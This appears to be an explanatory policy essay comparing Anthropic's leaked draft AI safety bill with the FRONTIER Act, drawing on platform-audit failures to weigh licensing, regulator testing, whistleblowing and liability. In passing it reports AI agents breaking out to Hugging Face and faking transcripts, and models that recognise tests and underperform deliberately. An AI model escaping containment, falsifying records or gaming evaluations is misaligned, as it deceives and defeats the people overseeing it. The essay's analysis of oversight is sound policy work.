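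In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that evaluators would register with the department.

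| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that certify themselves and register |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department | Nobody |
| Who hires and pays | The developer hires the evaluator | The developer may pay, if payment does not depend on the results |
| If an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours | It tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
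| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | A federal court, at the department's request |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That is roughly what happened in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than the cost of doing them properly. But Gujarat certified its auditors, so the experiment also raises doubts about the FRONTIER Act. Certification did not prevent false reports while plants still chose and paid their auditors, and neither American proposal takes that choice away from the developer.

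A reasonable argument against licences is that they give officials power over who may judge a company. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. A government that disliked a developer could license only evaluators who shared its view. But Congress could address this without letting evaluators certify themselves. It could let courts review licensing decisions or have an independent body set the standards.

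According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the threshold for blocking a model in Anthropic's draft is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide whether to block a model without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. An evaluator's warning would therefore carry less weight than under the FRONTIER Act, where the Secretary could act on a preliminary finding for up to 45 days.

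Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some other objections, which may or may not include licensing. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

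The FRONTIER Act would probably miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law. The under secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the act to those models.

Neither proposal was close to becoming law in autumn 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

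### Testing by the regulator

A regulator that runs its own tests depends less on the honesty of the company or its auditor. The Commission's test purchases on Temu helped show that the company had underestimated its risks, and the AI Act lets the Commission test models too. In the United States, a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

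The main cost is expert staff, whom AI companies can usually pay more. A regulator can also test only a few models and risks, and a company may later cite a passed test in its defence. Limited staff are probably best used to check the claims that a developer's whole safety argument depends on. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add containment rules to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A regulator could test compliance with such rules by trying to break out of the developer's sandbox before the developer puts a dangerous model in it.

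### Insiders, records and false statements

Employees often know what an assessment leaves out. TikTok's staff, for example, knew that its screen-time tool barely reduced teenagers' use, but the public learned this only by accident. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger to the public, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not be covered. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no protection for whistleblowers.

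*Frontier AI Auditing* would go further at its highest level by offering bounties to people who report undisclosed computing power. Bounties could attract false alarms and encourage people to leak trade secrets. More fundamentally, somebody has to notice a problem before they can report it. Whistleblower protection would not have helped with Anthropic's missing filters while nobody at the company knew about them.

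Liability for false statements gives the company as a whole an incentive to be accurate. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a breach lasting a year. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid evaluators from making material misrepresentations. There is little evidence that liability makes companies more candid, but Anthropic was plainer about its research speed in a securities filing, over which investors can sue, than in its risk report.

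One objection to liability for false statements is that it also makes companies vague. Platforms already write their assessments defensively, and a developer can hardly be wrong if it claims only that a risk is "moderate". The law therefore needs to require specific statements, such as test scores and the number of users without a given safeguard. It should probably also penalize companies less if they promptly correct honest mistakes, or they will have a reason to hide those mistakes.

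Someone who wants to prove a statement false also needs records from the time. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act provides for neither such records nor truly independent verification, so oversight would begin too late. Keeping records is cheap compared with an audit, and YouTube's auditor similarly recommended that the company give fuller reasons for its risk ratings. For AI, the records also need protection from the models, since investigators found fake transcripts after the OpenAI incident.

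### Failures that would remain

| Observed failure | Most relevant remedy | Main gap in that remedy |
|---|---|---|
| X replaced a critical auditor | Assigned auditors and central payment | Most audit firms may share the same cautious approach |
| Platforms supplied the standard for their own audits | Evaluators' methods, with government approval | Officials may approve weak methods |
| Companies scored similar risks in different ways | A common test case; standard scenarios | Companies can prepare for a known test |
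| Temu ignored evidence about its own marketplace | Testing by the regulator | It works only for risks that someone can test |
| TikTok left out its own test results | Whistleblower protection; liability for misleading omissions | Somebody must come forward or find the records |
| Anthropic's filters were off for contractors | Audits that sample systems in use | The fault may lie outside the sample |

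None of these remedies solves the problem of models that recognise tests. A second-level audit would use access to a model's internal workings to check whether it deliberately performs badly, but a licensed independent evaluator can still get a misleading result from a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. Re-checks don't help if the model recognises them.

They also can't make up for the lack of a record of AI catastrophes. The Gujarat reform worked because reports could be checked against a waste water sample ten days later, but a careful, independent evaluator who says that a model is very unlikely to escape human control could still be wrong.

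Disagreements about values would also remain. A legislature can decide for legal purposes how much late-night scrolling or political outrage is too much, but companies and campaigners will keep disputing the answer.

Finally, a company can assess a risk accurately and still do little about it. The Commission provisionally found that Temu had done this with toys. Better evidence makes it easier to punish such a company, but the regulator still has to act while the product is in use.
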